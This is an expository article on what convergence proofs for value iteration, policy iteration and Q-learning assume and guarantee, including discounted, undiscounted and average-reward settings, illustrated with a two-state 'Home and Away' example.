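# What the convergence proofs for Q-learning, value iteration and policy iteration assume and guarantee

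## What do value iteration, policy iteration and Q-learning do?

Value iteration, policy iteration and Q-learning are algorithms for finding the best way to act when each choice affects the situation in which the next one is made. Examples include moving rental cars between two depots overnight and playing backgammon. Value iteration and policy iteration compute an answer from a complete description of the problem. They belong to dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman set out in the 1950s. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does not need this description. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn good behaviour from the rewards that follow its actions. Each algorithm has a convergence proof, which shows that under stated conditions, if run for long enough, the algorithm reaches an optimal answer or gets as close to one as desired.

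### The decision problem

*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, describes an agent and an environment that interact in discrete steps. At each step the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then returns a reward, a single number, and moves to a next state. The move can be random, so the environment's description includes a transition probability P(s′|s,a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.

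A problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP, if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on the state more than on the world, because the state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. A finite MDP has finitely many states and actions, so a computer can store a separate number for each state or each state-action pair. Methods that do this are called tabular. Infinite-horizon models, in which the decisions never end, usually also assume that the transition probabilities and rewards are stationary, meaning that they stay the same from one step to the next. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) makes this assumption explicitly.

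A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may name one action in each state (a deterministic policy) or give probabilities for several, and it may look only at the current state or at the whole history. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step. To compare policies one needs a score, and the usual score is the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones scaled down:

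G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% of the same reward now, and a reward ten steps later for about 35%. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the discounted rewards have a finite total even over infinitely many steps. For example, a constant reward r at every step adds up to r/(1 − γ).

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from starting there and following the policy. The Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. V* and Q* are these values under an optimal policy. There may be several optimal policies, but they all share the same Q* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992, *Q-Learning*).

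Q* satisfies an equation that all three algorithms exploit, the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ max_a′ Q*(s′,a′) ]

Q*(s,a), the best expected return after taking action a in state s, equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. There is one such equation and one unknown for each state-action pair. The maximum over actions makes the system nonlinear, so people usually solve it by iteration. The optimal state value V*(s) is the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions available in s.

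Anyone who has the Q* table can act optimally by picking the action with the highest entry in each state. The policy that does this for a given table is called the greedy policy. Hence a finite discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. Ding (2026), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, takes this fact as the starting point for value-based methods. Puterman and Chan give the stronger result that such a policy is optimal even among policies that use the full history and randomise. Once the agent is in state s, the past doesn't affect what can happen next, so remembering it cannot help. Choosing randomly between two actions gives a weighted average of their Q-values, which is never above the larger of the two.

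### Home and Away

A small deterministic MDP illustrates all this with numbers. It has two states, Home and Away, two actions in each, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | stay | 1 | Home | 17.2 |
| Home | go | 0 | Away | 18 |
| Away | stay | 2 | Away | 20 |
| Away | return | 0 | Home | 16.2 |

The last column can be worked out by hand. No step gives a reward above 2, so no return can exceed 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Staying Away forever achieves this maximum, so V*(Away) = 20. From Home, staying forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while going immediately gives 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, and going later gives less. So V*(Home) = 18. The two remaining entries are 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 for staying Home one more step and then acting optimally, and 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 for returning from Away. The optimal policy is to go when Home and stay when Away.

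Staying Home for one extra step gains a reward of 1 but delays a future worth 18, which reduces its value by a tenth, or 1.8. The net loss is 0.8, the difference between 18 and 17.2.

The best choice depends on the discount factor γ as well as the rewards. Going is worth 2γ/(1 − γ) and staying Home forever is worth 1/(1 − γ), so going is better only when γ is above one half, and an agent with γ = 0.4 should stay Home.

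### The algorithms

Value iteration starts with any table of values and repeatedly computes the next table by putting the current one into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

```
Value iteration (needs P and R)
  V(s) ← any number, for every state s
  repeat
      W(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)], for every s
      change ← largest |W(s) − V(s)|
      V ← W
  until change < tolerance
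  output the greedy policy for V
```

The rule that turns V into W is the Bellman optimality operator. Starting from zeros, Home and Away goes as follows.

| Sweep | V(Home) | V(Away) | Greedy choice at Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | stay |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | stay |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.8 | go |
| 3 | 3.42 | 5.42 | go |
| 10 | 11.03 | 13.03 | go |

Policy iteration updates the policy directly. It computes the current policy's true value, then changes the action in every state where a one-step lookahead finds a better one.

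```
Policy iteration (needs P and R)
  π(s) ← any action, for every state s
  repeat
      evaluate: solve V(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,π(s)) [R(s,π(s),s′) + γ V(s′)]
                for all states together
      improve:  in each s, find the action a with the highest
                Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′)]
                and switch π(s) to it if it is strictly better
  until no action changed
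  output π
```

Evaluating a policy involves no maximum, so it means solving a system of linear equations. Suppose the first policy is to stay in both states. Its values are 10 at Home and 20 at Away. Under these values, going from Home is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, compared with 10 for staying, so the policy switches there. Returning from Away is worth only 9, so the policy still stays there. The new policy has values 18 at Home and 20 at Away. Under the new values, staying at Home is worth 17.2, compared with 18 for going. No action changes, and the algorithm stops. The pseudocode changes an action only if the new one is "strictly better". Without this condition, as in the version Sutton and Barto print for teaching, the algorithm can switch forever between equally good policies.

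Sutton and Barto show that value iteration is policy iteration with the evaluation step cut to a single sweep through the states. Both algorithms need P and R in full, and in many real problems nobody can write these down.

Q-learning replaces them with experience. The agent acts, sees one reward and one next state, and nudges a single entry of its table.

```
Q-learning (needs only samples)
  Q(s,a) ← any number, for every pair (s,a)
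  repeat
      in state s, take some action a
      observe the reward r and the next state s′
      Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]
```

Each update moves the old estimate toward the new evidence, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), by a fraction α of the gap between them, called the step size or learning rate. The new evidence is the bracketed expression from the Bellman equation, with one observed next state in place of the average over all of them. The transition probabilities do not appear in the update, as Regehr and Ayoub (2021) remark in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*. They affect it only through how often each next state occurs. Watkins and Dayan describe Q-learning as a form of dynamic programming that updates entries one at a time, as experience supplies them.

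Suppose α = ½, the table starts at zero, and the agent starts at Home, stays once, goes to Away, stays there once, returns, and goes again. Staying Home gives a reward of 1, so its entry moves halfway from 0 to 1, to 0.5. Going gives no reward and leads to a state whose entries are still zero, so its entry remains 0. The entry for staying Away moves to 1. Returning has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so its entry moves to 0.225. When the agent goes for the second time, the table has a nonzero entry for Away, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the entry for going rises to 0.45. After these five steps the table still ranks staying Home (0.5) above going (0.45), although going is better.

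### What "it converges" can mean

Saying that one of these algorithms converges can mean that its table, its greedy policy, or the agent's behaviour converges. The table converges if its entries approach V* or Q*. The greedy policy converges if, from some point on, the actions with the highest entries are optimal. Behaviour converges if the agent comes to act optimally while it is running. These are separate claims that are easy to confuse.

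In the Home and Away example, the greedy policy is already optimal after two sweeps of value iteration, when the values are 1.9 and 3.8, far from the true values of 18 and 20. A nearly correct table can also give a bad policy. If the entry for staying Home were 17.7 instead of 17.2, and the entry for going Away were 17.6 instead of 18, each would be within 3% of its true value, but the greedy policy would stay Home forever and earn 10 instead of 18.

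If the table converges, this cannot go on indefinitely. In every state where some action is worse than the best, there is a gap between the best Q-value and the next lower one, and in a finite MDP the smallest of these gaps is positive. Once every entry is within less than half that gap of its true value, no inferior action can have the highest value in the table. The smallest gap in Home and Away is 0.8, at Home, so the greedy policy is optimal whenever all errors are below 0.4. If the table converges, the greedy policy is therefore optimal from some finite time on, but a learner that does not know Q* does not know the gap either, so it cannot tell from the table alone when that time has been reached.

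The classical theorem guarantees that value iteration's table converges to the optimal values and that its greedy policy is optimal after finitely many sweeps. The table may never be exact. For example, starting from zeros, V(Away) after k sweeps is 20(1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is always below 20. Policy iteration with exact evaluation stops at an optimal policy with that policy's exact values, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies and each change is a strict improvement. Both algorithms run before anyone acts, so neither theorem guarantees optimal behaviour, which also requires that somebody follow the computed policy and that the P and R used to compute it were correct.

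The difference matters more in Q-learning, because the agent acts while it learns. Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry of Q converges to the matching entry of Q* with probability 1, under conditions on the rewards, the step sizes and how often each state-action pair comes up. By the gap argument, the greedy policy becomes optimal too. The theorem leaves the agent's behaviour almost entirely open. It requires that every action be tried in every state infinitely often, but Watkins and Dayan add that an experience need not start in the state where the previous one ended.

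An agent in the Home and Away example that always chooses its action by tossing a fair coin tries every action in each state infinitely often. With suitable step sizes, its table therefore converges to the Q* given above, and choosing the highest-valued action in each state is optimal. But the agent still chooses by coin toss, so its own expected return is 7.25 from Home and 7.75 from Away, compared with 18 and 20 for the policy it has learned.

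A common, milder version of that agent is the ε-greedy agent, which takes the greedy action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, picks at random among all the actions. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, it takes the inferior one on one step in twenty. Even with a perfect Q* table in Home and Away, it earns about 16.3 from Home and 18.2 from Away, roughly a tenth below the optimum, for as long as it keeps exploring at that rate.

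Sutton and Barto measured the same effect on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with a single state and ten actions whose average rewards the learner had to discover over 1,000 steps. The learner with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action but never chose it more than 91% of the time, because it chose greedily 90% of the time and its random choices added only another 1%. A learner that never explored had no such limit but did worse, because in about two thirds of the problems its first samples of the best action were disappointing and it never tried that action again.

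## Why does value iteration converge, and what happens without a discount factor?

When γ < 1, value iteration converges because each sweep multiplies the distance between its value table and the optimal one by at most γ. This argument fails at γ = 1, so convergence proofs for undiscounted problems need other assumptions.

### The contraction proof

Write T for the Bellman optimality operator, so that one sweep turns the table V into TV:

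(TV)(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The maximum norm measures the distance between two tables V and W as their largest absolute difference at any state, ‖V − W‖ = max_s |V(s) − W(s)|.

Take one state and one action, and subtract the expression for W from the expression for V. The rewards and probabilities are the same in both, so the rewards cancel. What remains is γ times an average of the differences V(s′) − W(s′). No average exceeds its largest member, so the result is at most γ‖V − W‖ in size. Choosing the best action in each table cannot widen this gap, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most d in every position, their maxima also differ by at most d. Therefore

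‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

An operator that satisfies such an inequality with a factor below 1 is a contraction. It can have only one fixed point, meaning a table that a sweep leaves unchanged. If V and W were both fixed points, the distance between them would be at most γ times itself, and only zero satisfies that. Since V* solves the Bellman equation, V* is the fixed point. Putting V* in place of W and repeating the inequality k times gives the error bound

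‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γᵏ ‖V_0 − V*‖.

The Banach fixed-point theorem generalizes this argument. *CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) uses the theorem to prove that value iteration and policy iteration converge, and the proof-checking program Coq verifies each step.

Here are the first three sweeps on Home and Away, starting from zeros.

| Sweep | Staying Home | Going | Error at Home | Error at Away | Largest error |
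|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 14.58 | 14.58 | 14.58 |

The largest error falls by exactly 10% in each sweep, so the bound is tight in this example. In the third sweep, going has a higher estimated value than staying for the first time, but the gap argument guarantees an optimal greedy policy only once the error is below 0.4, which takes 38 sweeps.

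If value iteration starts from a table of zeros, V_k(s) is the best return that an agent can collect in k steps from state s, which Vajjha and colleagues also prove formally. An agent at Home with two steps left should stay, because staying returns 1.9 and going returns 1.8. With three steps left, it should go. The best action can therefore depend on the time remaining when a problem has a deadline, and a single fixed rule suffices only when the decisions never end.

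The error bound contains V*, which nobody knows in advance, but the same inequality gives a bound that a program can compute:

‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · ‖V_k − V_{k−1}‖.

In the third sweep, the largest change is 1.62, at Away. Multiplying it by 0.9/0.1 = 9 gives 14.58, which here equals the true error. This is why the pseudocode for value iteration can stop when the change is small.

A similar calculation bounds the loss from acting on an imperfect table. If every Q-value is within ε of the truth, the greedy action is at most 2ε worse than the best one. The agent may repeat that loss at every step, so the total discounted loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). In the previous section, a nearly correct table kept the agent at Home. Each extra stay loses 0.8, and these losses add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8, the whole difference between the agent's return of 10 and the optimal 18.

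### Where the assumptions enter

With finitely many states and actions, the largest difference between two tables exists and some action attains the maximum. With infinitely many states, two tables can be infinitely far apart, so proofs usually allow only bounded tables. The rewards must then be bounded too, or a single sweep could produce an unbounded table. Fixed expected rewards in a finite MDP are always bounded because there are finitely many of them.

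The rewards and probabilities cancel because they are stationary. If they changed between sweeps, each sweep would still shrink distances, but the target could differ from the previous sweep's.

The discount factor appears in the proof only as a multiplier on the value of the next state. With γ = 1, the same proof shows only that ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ ‖V − W‖. An operator with this property is called non-expansive, meaning that applying it never increases the distance between two value tables but may not reduce it.

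### Updating one state at a time

Value iteration doesn't need full sweeps. Asynchronous value iteration updates single states in any order and always uses the latest values. In Home and Away, updating Away before Home makes going look better immediately, because Away already has the value 2 when Home is updated, and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is greater than 1.

To finish the convergence proof, suppose that every entry in the table is within D of its true value. Updating a state brings its entry within γD of its true value, and later updates keep it there. Once every state has been updated, the whole table is within γD of V*, and the argument repeats from this smaller distance. Some states can be updated more often than others, but every state must keep being updated forever.

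If an algorithm stops updating Away while its entry is still 0, the table converges to the wrong values, with Home's entry approaching 10, and the greedy policy stays at Home.

In 1982, Bertsekas developed a version of this argument for several processors working in parallel. Each processor may use outdated copies of the others' values, as long as it eventually discards each copy. *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994) extended that version to updates with random noise, which gives a proof that Q-learning converges.

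### The discount factor is part of the question

A smaller γ gives a faster convergence guarantee, but it can also change which policy is best. By the bound γᵏ, the guaranteed error after ten sweeps is 35% of the initial error for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01% for γ = 0.4. In Home and Away, the best policy changes at γ = 0.5, so with γ = 0.4 value iteration converges quickly to a policy of staying.

The transitions and rewards are the same on both sides of that threshold. "Optimal" in the convergence theorem means optimal for the chosen γ, so the theorem holds both for the agent that earns 1 per step at Home and for the agent that gives up one step's reward to earn 2 per step from then on. At γ = 0.4, value iteration converges, but the resulting policy stays at Home even if the designer wanted the second behaviour.

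### What goes wrong at γ = 1

With γ = 1, every reward counts fully, but value iteration may not converge. In Home and Away, the sweeps give (1, 2), (2, 4), (4, 6), (6, 8) and so on, with Home's value first, and both values keep growing by 2 per sweep. No finite table solves the Bellman equation, because V(Away) would have to equal 2 + V(Away).

In other problems, the Bellman equation has too many solutions. Suppose an agent can wait indefinitely with reward 0, or leave through an exit that gives reward −1 and ends the problem. The Bellman equation for the waiting state is V = max(V, −1), and every number from −1 upward solves it. Value iteration that starts at 5 stays at 5. If it starts at −3, it moves to −1 and stops. The true optimum is 0, which the agent gets by waiting forever, and value iteration finds it only if it starts at 0. With any γ below 1, the equation becomes V = max(γV, −1),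 whose only solution is 0.

Without a discount factor, value iteration can also oscillate, even if every sweep subtracts the average reward per step. Suppose a process alternates between states A and B, with only one action in each, and earns a reward of 1 on leaving A and 0 on leaving B. Its long-run average reward is ½ per step. If the values start at zero and every sweep subtracts ½, the values of A and B alternate between (½, −½) and (0, 0) forever.

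This is because, if the difference between the two entries is d in one sweep, it is 1 − d in the next, so each sweep reflects d about ½. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses the map T(x) = −x as its example of an operator that is non-expansive but not a contraction, and the MDP with two alternating states behaves the same way.

### Problems that end

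Total reward without discounting makes sense if the process eventually stops. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the process ends at a terminal state that gives no further reward, and the aim is to maximize the total reward before reaching it. A policy is proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise.

If every policy is proper, the undiscounted update is still a contraction, but under a different measure of distance. Let w(s) be the longest expected time to termination from s, over all policies. Each step takes one unit of time, so the average of w over the next states is at most w(s) − 1 for any action. If the distance between two tables V and W is the largest value of |V(s) − W(s)|/w(s), the update is a contraction with factor 1 − 1/w_max in place of γ, where w_max is the largest value of w. If w_max is ten steps, this factor is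 0.9. Discounting is a special case, since γ = 0.9 gives the same expected returns as an undiscounted process that ends with probability 0.1 after each step.

Many problems also have policies that never finish, such as driving around a roundabout forever. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, replaced the requirement that all policies be proper with two weaker conditions: at least one policy must be proper, and every improper policy must have a total reward of minus infinity from at least one state. Under these conditions, as Yu and Heidt (2026) restate the result in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, the optimal values are finite and are the only finite solution of the Bellman equation, and any policy that picks a maximising action in every state is both proper and optimal.

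The zero-reward waiting loop violates the condition on improper policies, because waiting forever gives a total reward of 0. If each waiting step gives a reward of −0.1 instead, the condition holds. The equation becomes V = max(V − 0.1, −1), whose only solution is −1. Value iteration starting from 5 lowers V by 0.1 per sweep and reaches −1 after 60 sweeps.

Tsitsiklis proved that undiscounted Q-learning converges when all policies are proper. Under the weaker pair of conditions, his proof also required the table to stay bounded, which he could show when all costs and initial table entries are non-negative. His example is route-finding with random travel times of unknown distribution, where the weaker conditions amount to every cycle having a positive expected length. He left open whether the boundedness requirement was necessary. Yu and Heidt now state the convergence result for all problems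 that meet the two conditions, without requiring a separate guarantee of boundedness.

### Problems that never end

Some processes, such as a queue or a warehouse, have no end point and no natural discount. For them one can maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run, known as the gain. A constant gain of J turns the Bellman equation into

J + Q(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) [ R(s,a,s′) + max_a′ Q(s′,a′) ].

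The Q-values are now relative, measuring how much better or worse one starting point is than another, so adding the same constant to every entry gives another solution. In Home and Away the best gain is 2. If staying Away has the relative value 0, then going from Home to Away has −2, staying Home has −3 and returning from Away has −4. Going from Home to Away has −2 because that step earns no reward, which is 2 less than the gain.

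Relative value iteration finds these numbers by subtracting a common amount in each sweep so that the table stops growing. White (1963) gave the first version and Schweitzer (1971) generalised it. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Wan, Yu and Sutton, 2024) describes Schweitzer's form for Q-values. It subtracts the amount by which one chosen reference entry would have grown, then moves the table only a fraction of the way to the result. The partial step removes oscillation. In the alternating example, moving halfway takes d to the average of d and 1 − d, which is ½, the correct difference. The algorithm converges whenever the best gain is the same from every starting state.

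Discounting guarantees geometric convergence at a known rate, and without it convergence can be slower. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Rates of Value Iteration for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that an anchored variant, which mixes each new table with the starting one, reduces the error in the Bellman equation in proportion to 1/k after k sweeps. For a broad class of problems, it also proves a lower bound that matches this rate up to a factor of 8.

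Anything temporary also has no effect on the average. An agent that stays Home for a million steps and then goes has a gain of 2, the same as one that goes immediately.

Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, connected the two criteria by proving that every finite MDP has a threshold below 1 such that one stationary policy is optimal for every discount factor between the threshold and 1. This policy also has the best gain. The threshold exists because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Any two such ratios are either identical or cross at finitely many values of γ, so the ranking of the policies is fixed after the last crossing. In Home and Away, the last crossing is at γ = 0.5.

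The theorem doesn't give a discount factor that is safe for all problems. If the reward for staying Away were 1.01 instead of 2, going would be better only for γ above 1/1.01, or about 0.9901, and an agent with γ = 0.99 would stay Home. Finding the threshold requires the transition probabilities and rewards, which a learner doesn't know.

### Q-learning for average reward

Schwartz (1993), in *A Reinforcement Learning Method for Maximizing Undiscounted Rewards*, proposed R-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the gain beside the table and subtracts it from each observed reward. Singh (1994), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes*, derived related methods directly from the average-reward equations, including a variation on R-learning, and tested them in preliminary experiments. Neither paper included a convergence proof.

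Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar (2001), in *Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes with Average Cost*, supplied one for a method they called RVI Q-learning, after relative value iteration. Its update is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r − f(Q) + max_a′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where f(Q) is a number computed from the table, such as one fixed entry, the largest entry or the mean. If the whole table drifts upward, f(Q) rises and pushes it back. In the limit f(Q) equals the best gain. In Home and Away, with the entry for staying Away as f, the four entries settle at 2 for staying Away, 0 for going, −1 for staying Home and −2 for returning.

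Their theorem doesn't cover Home and Away, however. It assumes that the MDP is unichain, meaning that every fixed policy eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, the same set wherever it starts. It also assumes that one particular state belongs to this set under all policies. The policy of staying in both states violates the unichain assumption, because it remains in whichever state it starts in.

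Wan, Naik and Sutton (2021), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, broadened the class of MDPs with Differential Q-learning, which uses the same error to update its gain estimate and its table. They replaced the unichain assumption with a weakly communicating MDP, in which some policy leads from any state to any other, apart from states that the process leaves for good under every policy. They also assumed that the relative values are unique up to a constant. Home and Away meets both conditions.

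The uniqueness assumption excludes some MDPs. If the reward for staying Away were lowered to 1, the same as for staying Home, moving would lose one step's reward and gain nothing, so the relative values of the two states could differ by any amount between −1 and 1. Wan, Yu and Sutton use this problem as an example. They proved that RVI Q-learning still converges in every weakly communicating MDP, but to a set of solutions instead of a single table. Acting greedily on any solution in the set is optimal.

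Convergence also requires stronger conditions on the data than in the discounted case, where it is enough to keep updating every state-action pair forever. The theorem of Wan and colleagues requires that all pairs be updated comparably often, so that no pair's share of the updates shrinks to zero.

### How fast, and for which MDPs

All of these theorems describe what happens eventually. Results on speed arrived much later, and they divide by the structure that they assume.

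In *From Set Convergence to Pointwise Convergence*, Chen and Nanda (2025) proved that the mean-squared error of a learner following one continuous stream of experience falls roughly as 1/k after k updates. They measured error by the span, the gap between the largest and smallest entries, which ignores a constant added to the whole table. They assumed that the Bellman operator is a contraction in this measure. One sufficient condition is that any two state-action pairs have some possible next state in common. Their algorithm ties each pair's step size to its own visit count. With one step size shared by all pairs, it generally fails to reach any solution, because each update adds a share of the average reward and the entries that the learner visits more often would climb faster.

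*Achieving ε⁻² Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the contraction instead of assuming it. The paper assumes reachability, meaning that some state can be reached from everywhere under every fixed policy. It then makes the process lazy, so that at each step it stays put with probability ½ and otherwise moves as before. This preserves the optimal policies and removes periodic behavior like that of the two alternating states, where two copies of the process that start in different states never meet. In the lazy version, any two copies have some chance of meeting within a fixed number of steps. Using a distance that takes that many future steps into account, the paper turns this chance into a contraction at every step.

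The learner then needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for an error of ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Chen and colleagues report that an earlier method, which gradually raises the discount factor toward 1, needs samples in proportion to 1/ε⁹, so halving the error takes 512 times as many.

Kar and colleagues replaced contraction with a weaker property, linear regularity, which means that if one update barely changes a table, some exact solution must be nearby. Some non-expansive maps lack this property because they move every distant point by the same small amount, however far it is from a solution. Kar and colleagues proved that it holds in every finite weakly communicating MDP. As a result, the table's distance to the solutions shrinks by a fixed fraction over each long block of updates, even if single updates make no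 progress. The greedy policy's expected shortfall in gain falls as 1/n, where n is the number of iterations.

The proof covers only the synchronous algorithm, in which every iteration draws a fresh sample for every state-action pair, so the learner needs a simulator. The constants are also very large. For Home and Away, the bound stays above 1, the largest possible shortfall, until well past 10¹⁹ iterations. This calculation starts the table at zero and halves the rewards to fit the range from 0 to 1 that the theorem assumes. In value iteration without discounting, going has the highest value by the third sweep. The theorem establishes the shape of the curve but is almost no help in predicting how long a learner will take on a particular problem.

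| Assumed structure | Results for average-reward Q-learning | Does Home and Away have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction in the span | Speed: Chen and Nanda | No |
| One state that every fixed policy can reach from everywhere | Speed: Chen and colleagues | No |
| Unichain, with a state common to all policies | Eventual convergence: Abounadi, Bertsekas and Borkar | No |
| Weakly communicating, relative values unique up to a constant | Eventual convergence: Wan, Naik and Sutton | Yes |
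| Weakly communicating | Eventual convergence: Wan and colleagues; speed: Kar and colleagues | Yes |

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) has since proved a convergence rate of roughly 1/n for learners that choose among options, which are multi-step actions such as "grasp the object".

According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022), Bartlett and Tewari (2009) observed that the weakly communicating class is the most general one in which a learner with a single stream of experience can be sure of identifying a policy with the best gain. For example, suppose Home and Away had no return action and the learner didn't know the reward at Away. If it went there to find out and the reward was 0, it would be stuck with 0 and could collect no more data about Home. If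 it never went, it couldn't rule out that the reward was 2.

Yu and Heidt argue that real systems often have this property, as when a robot descends a slope it cannot climb again. In these general problems, called multichain problems, the best gain can depend on the starting state. A policy must then do well within a region and also steer toward the right region. Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, designed faster versions of value iteration around this navigation problem.

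Yu and Heidt's learning algorithm requires knowing in advance which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or the rewards. It uses this information to divide the states into regions within which the learner can always get back to where it was. It runs RVI Q-learning inside each region, and ordinary undiscounted Q-learning to decide whether to stay in a region or leave it. The estimated gains converge to the best ones with probability 1, and after some finite time the policy has the best gain. The data may have to come from several runs, because a single run can enter a region and never leave it.

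## Why does policy iteration stop at an optimal policy, and how long can it take?

Policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds, because each change to the policy strictly improves it and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. This argument gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, which depends on the discount factor, on whether transitions are random, and on how many states' actions the algorithm changes at once.

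### The policy improvement theorem

Each round of policy iteration computes the state values V^π and Q-values Q^π of the current policy π exactly, then improves the policy. The advantage of action a in state s is Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s). If any states have an action with a positive advantage, the algorithm switches to such an action in at least one of them.

The policy improvement theorem guarantees that if a new policy π′ chooses an action with an advantage over π of zero or more in every state, then V^π′ is at least V^π everywhere, and strictly larger wherever the advantage is positive.

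To prove it, write T_π′ for the update that looks one step ahead using the actions of π′:

(T_π′V)(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,π′(s)) [ R(s,π′(s),s′) + γ V(s′) ]

The assumption about advantages means that V^π ≤ T_π′V^π in every state. Raising the entries of a table can only raise the entries of its update, so applying T_π′ to both sides preserves the inequality. Repeating this gives

V^π ≤ T_π′V^π ≤ T_π′²V^π ≤ … → V^π′.

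The k-th term is the value of following π′ for k steps and π after that. The terms converge to V^π′ because T_π′ is a contraction when γ < 1. Vajjha and colleagues checked this theorem in Coq using the general rule that if an order-preserving contraction lowers no entry of a table, its fixed point is at least as high as the table in every entry.

The theorem holds whether an algorithm switches one improvable state, some of them or all of them. In each case, the new policy is strictly better in at least one state (Scherrer 2013, *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*). Howard's rule, from Ronald Howard's 1960 book on dynamic programming, switches every improvable state to its best action.

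Since values never fall and at least one rises, the algorithm can't return to an earlier policy. It must therefore stop, and it stops only when no action has a positive advantage. The values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is V*, so the final policy is optimal.

Home and Away has four deterministic policies.

| At Home | At Away | Value of Home | Value of Away | Next policy under Howard's rule |
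|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | return | 0 | 0 | stay, stay |
| stay | return | 10 | 9 | stay, stay |
| stay | stay | 10 | 20 | go, stay |
| go | stay | 18 | 20 | none, already optimal |

Policy iteration needs one improvement if it starts from the policy that stays in both states, and two if it starts from either policy that returns from Away. In the first row, the lookahead value of staying Home is only 1, because the lookahead covers one step of staying followed by the old policy. The new policy is worth 10 there, because the agent keeps staying.

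### Bounds for a fixed discount factor

The proof limits the number of rounds only to the number of policies, which is 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 states with ten actions in each. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (Mansour and Singh, 1999) lowered the limit for Howard's rule from kⁿ to the order of kⁿ/n, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions in each. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (Hollanders and colleagues, 2014) reduced the constant factor in that limit to about k/(k − 1), which still allows about 10⁹⁸ rounds in the example.

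A fixed discount factor gives a far better bound. Under Howard's rule, T_π′V^π equals TV^π, the result of one sweep of value iteration from V^π, so the chain of inequalities shows that the new policy's value is at least TV^π in every state. Policy iteration therefore converges at least as fast as value iteration, counted in rounds, and each round multiplies the largest shortfall from V* by at most γ.

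This alone shows only that the policy becomes nearly optimal. Ye (2011) bounded how long the simplex method and policy iteration take to reach the exact optimum at a fixed discount rate, and Scherrer later tightened the bound. The idea is that policy iteration permanently discards a bad action every so often.

Let D be the largest loss, over all states, from taking the starting policy's action once and then acting optimally, and let s₀ be the state where it occurs. The starting policy loses at most D per step, so its total shortfall is at most D/(1 − γ). After k rounds the shortfall is at most γᵏD/(1 − γ), which is below D once γᵏ < 1 − γ. Any policy that still took the original action in s₀ would have a shortfall of at least D there, so by then the algorithm must have permanently dropped that action in s₀. The same argument then applies to the current policy and eliminates another action.

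If m is the number of state-action pairs, at most m − n actions can disappear this way, because every state keeps an optimal one. Scherrer's bound for Howard's rule is therefore

(m − n) · ⌈ 1/(1 − γ) · ln(1/(1 − γ)) ⌉ rounds.

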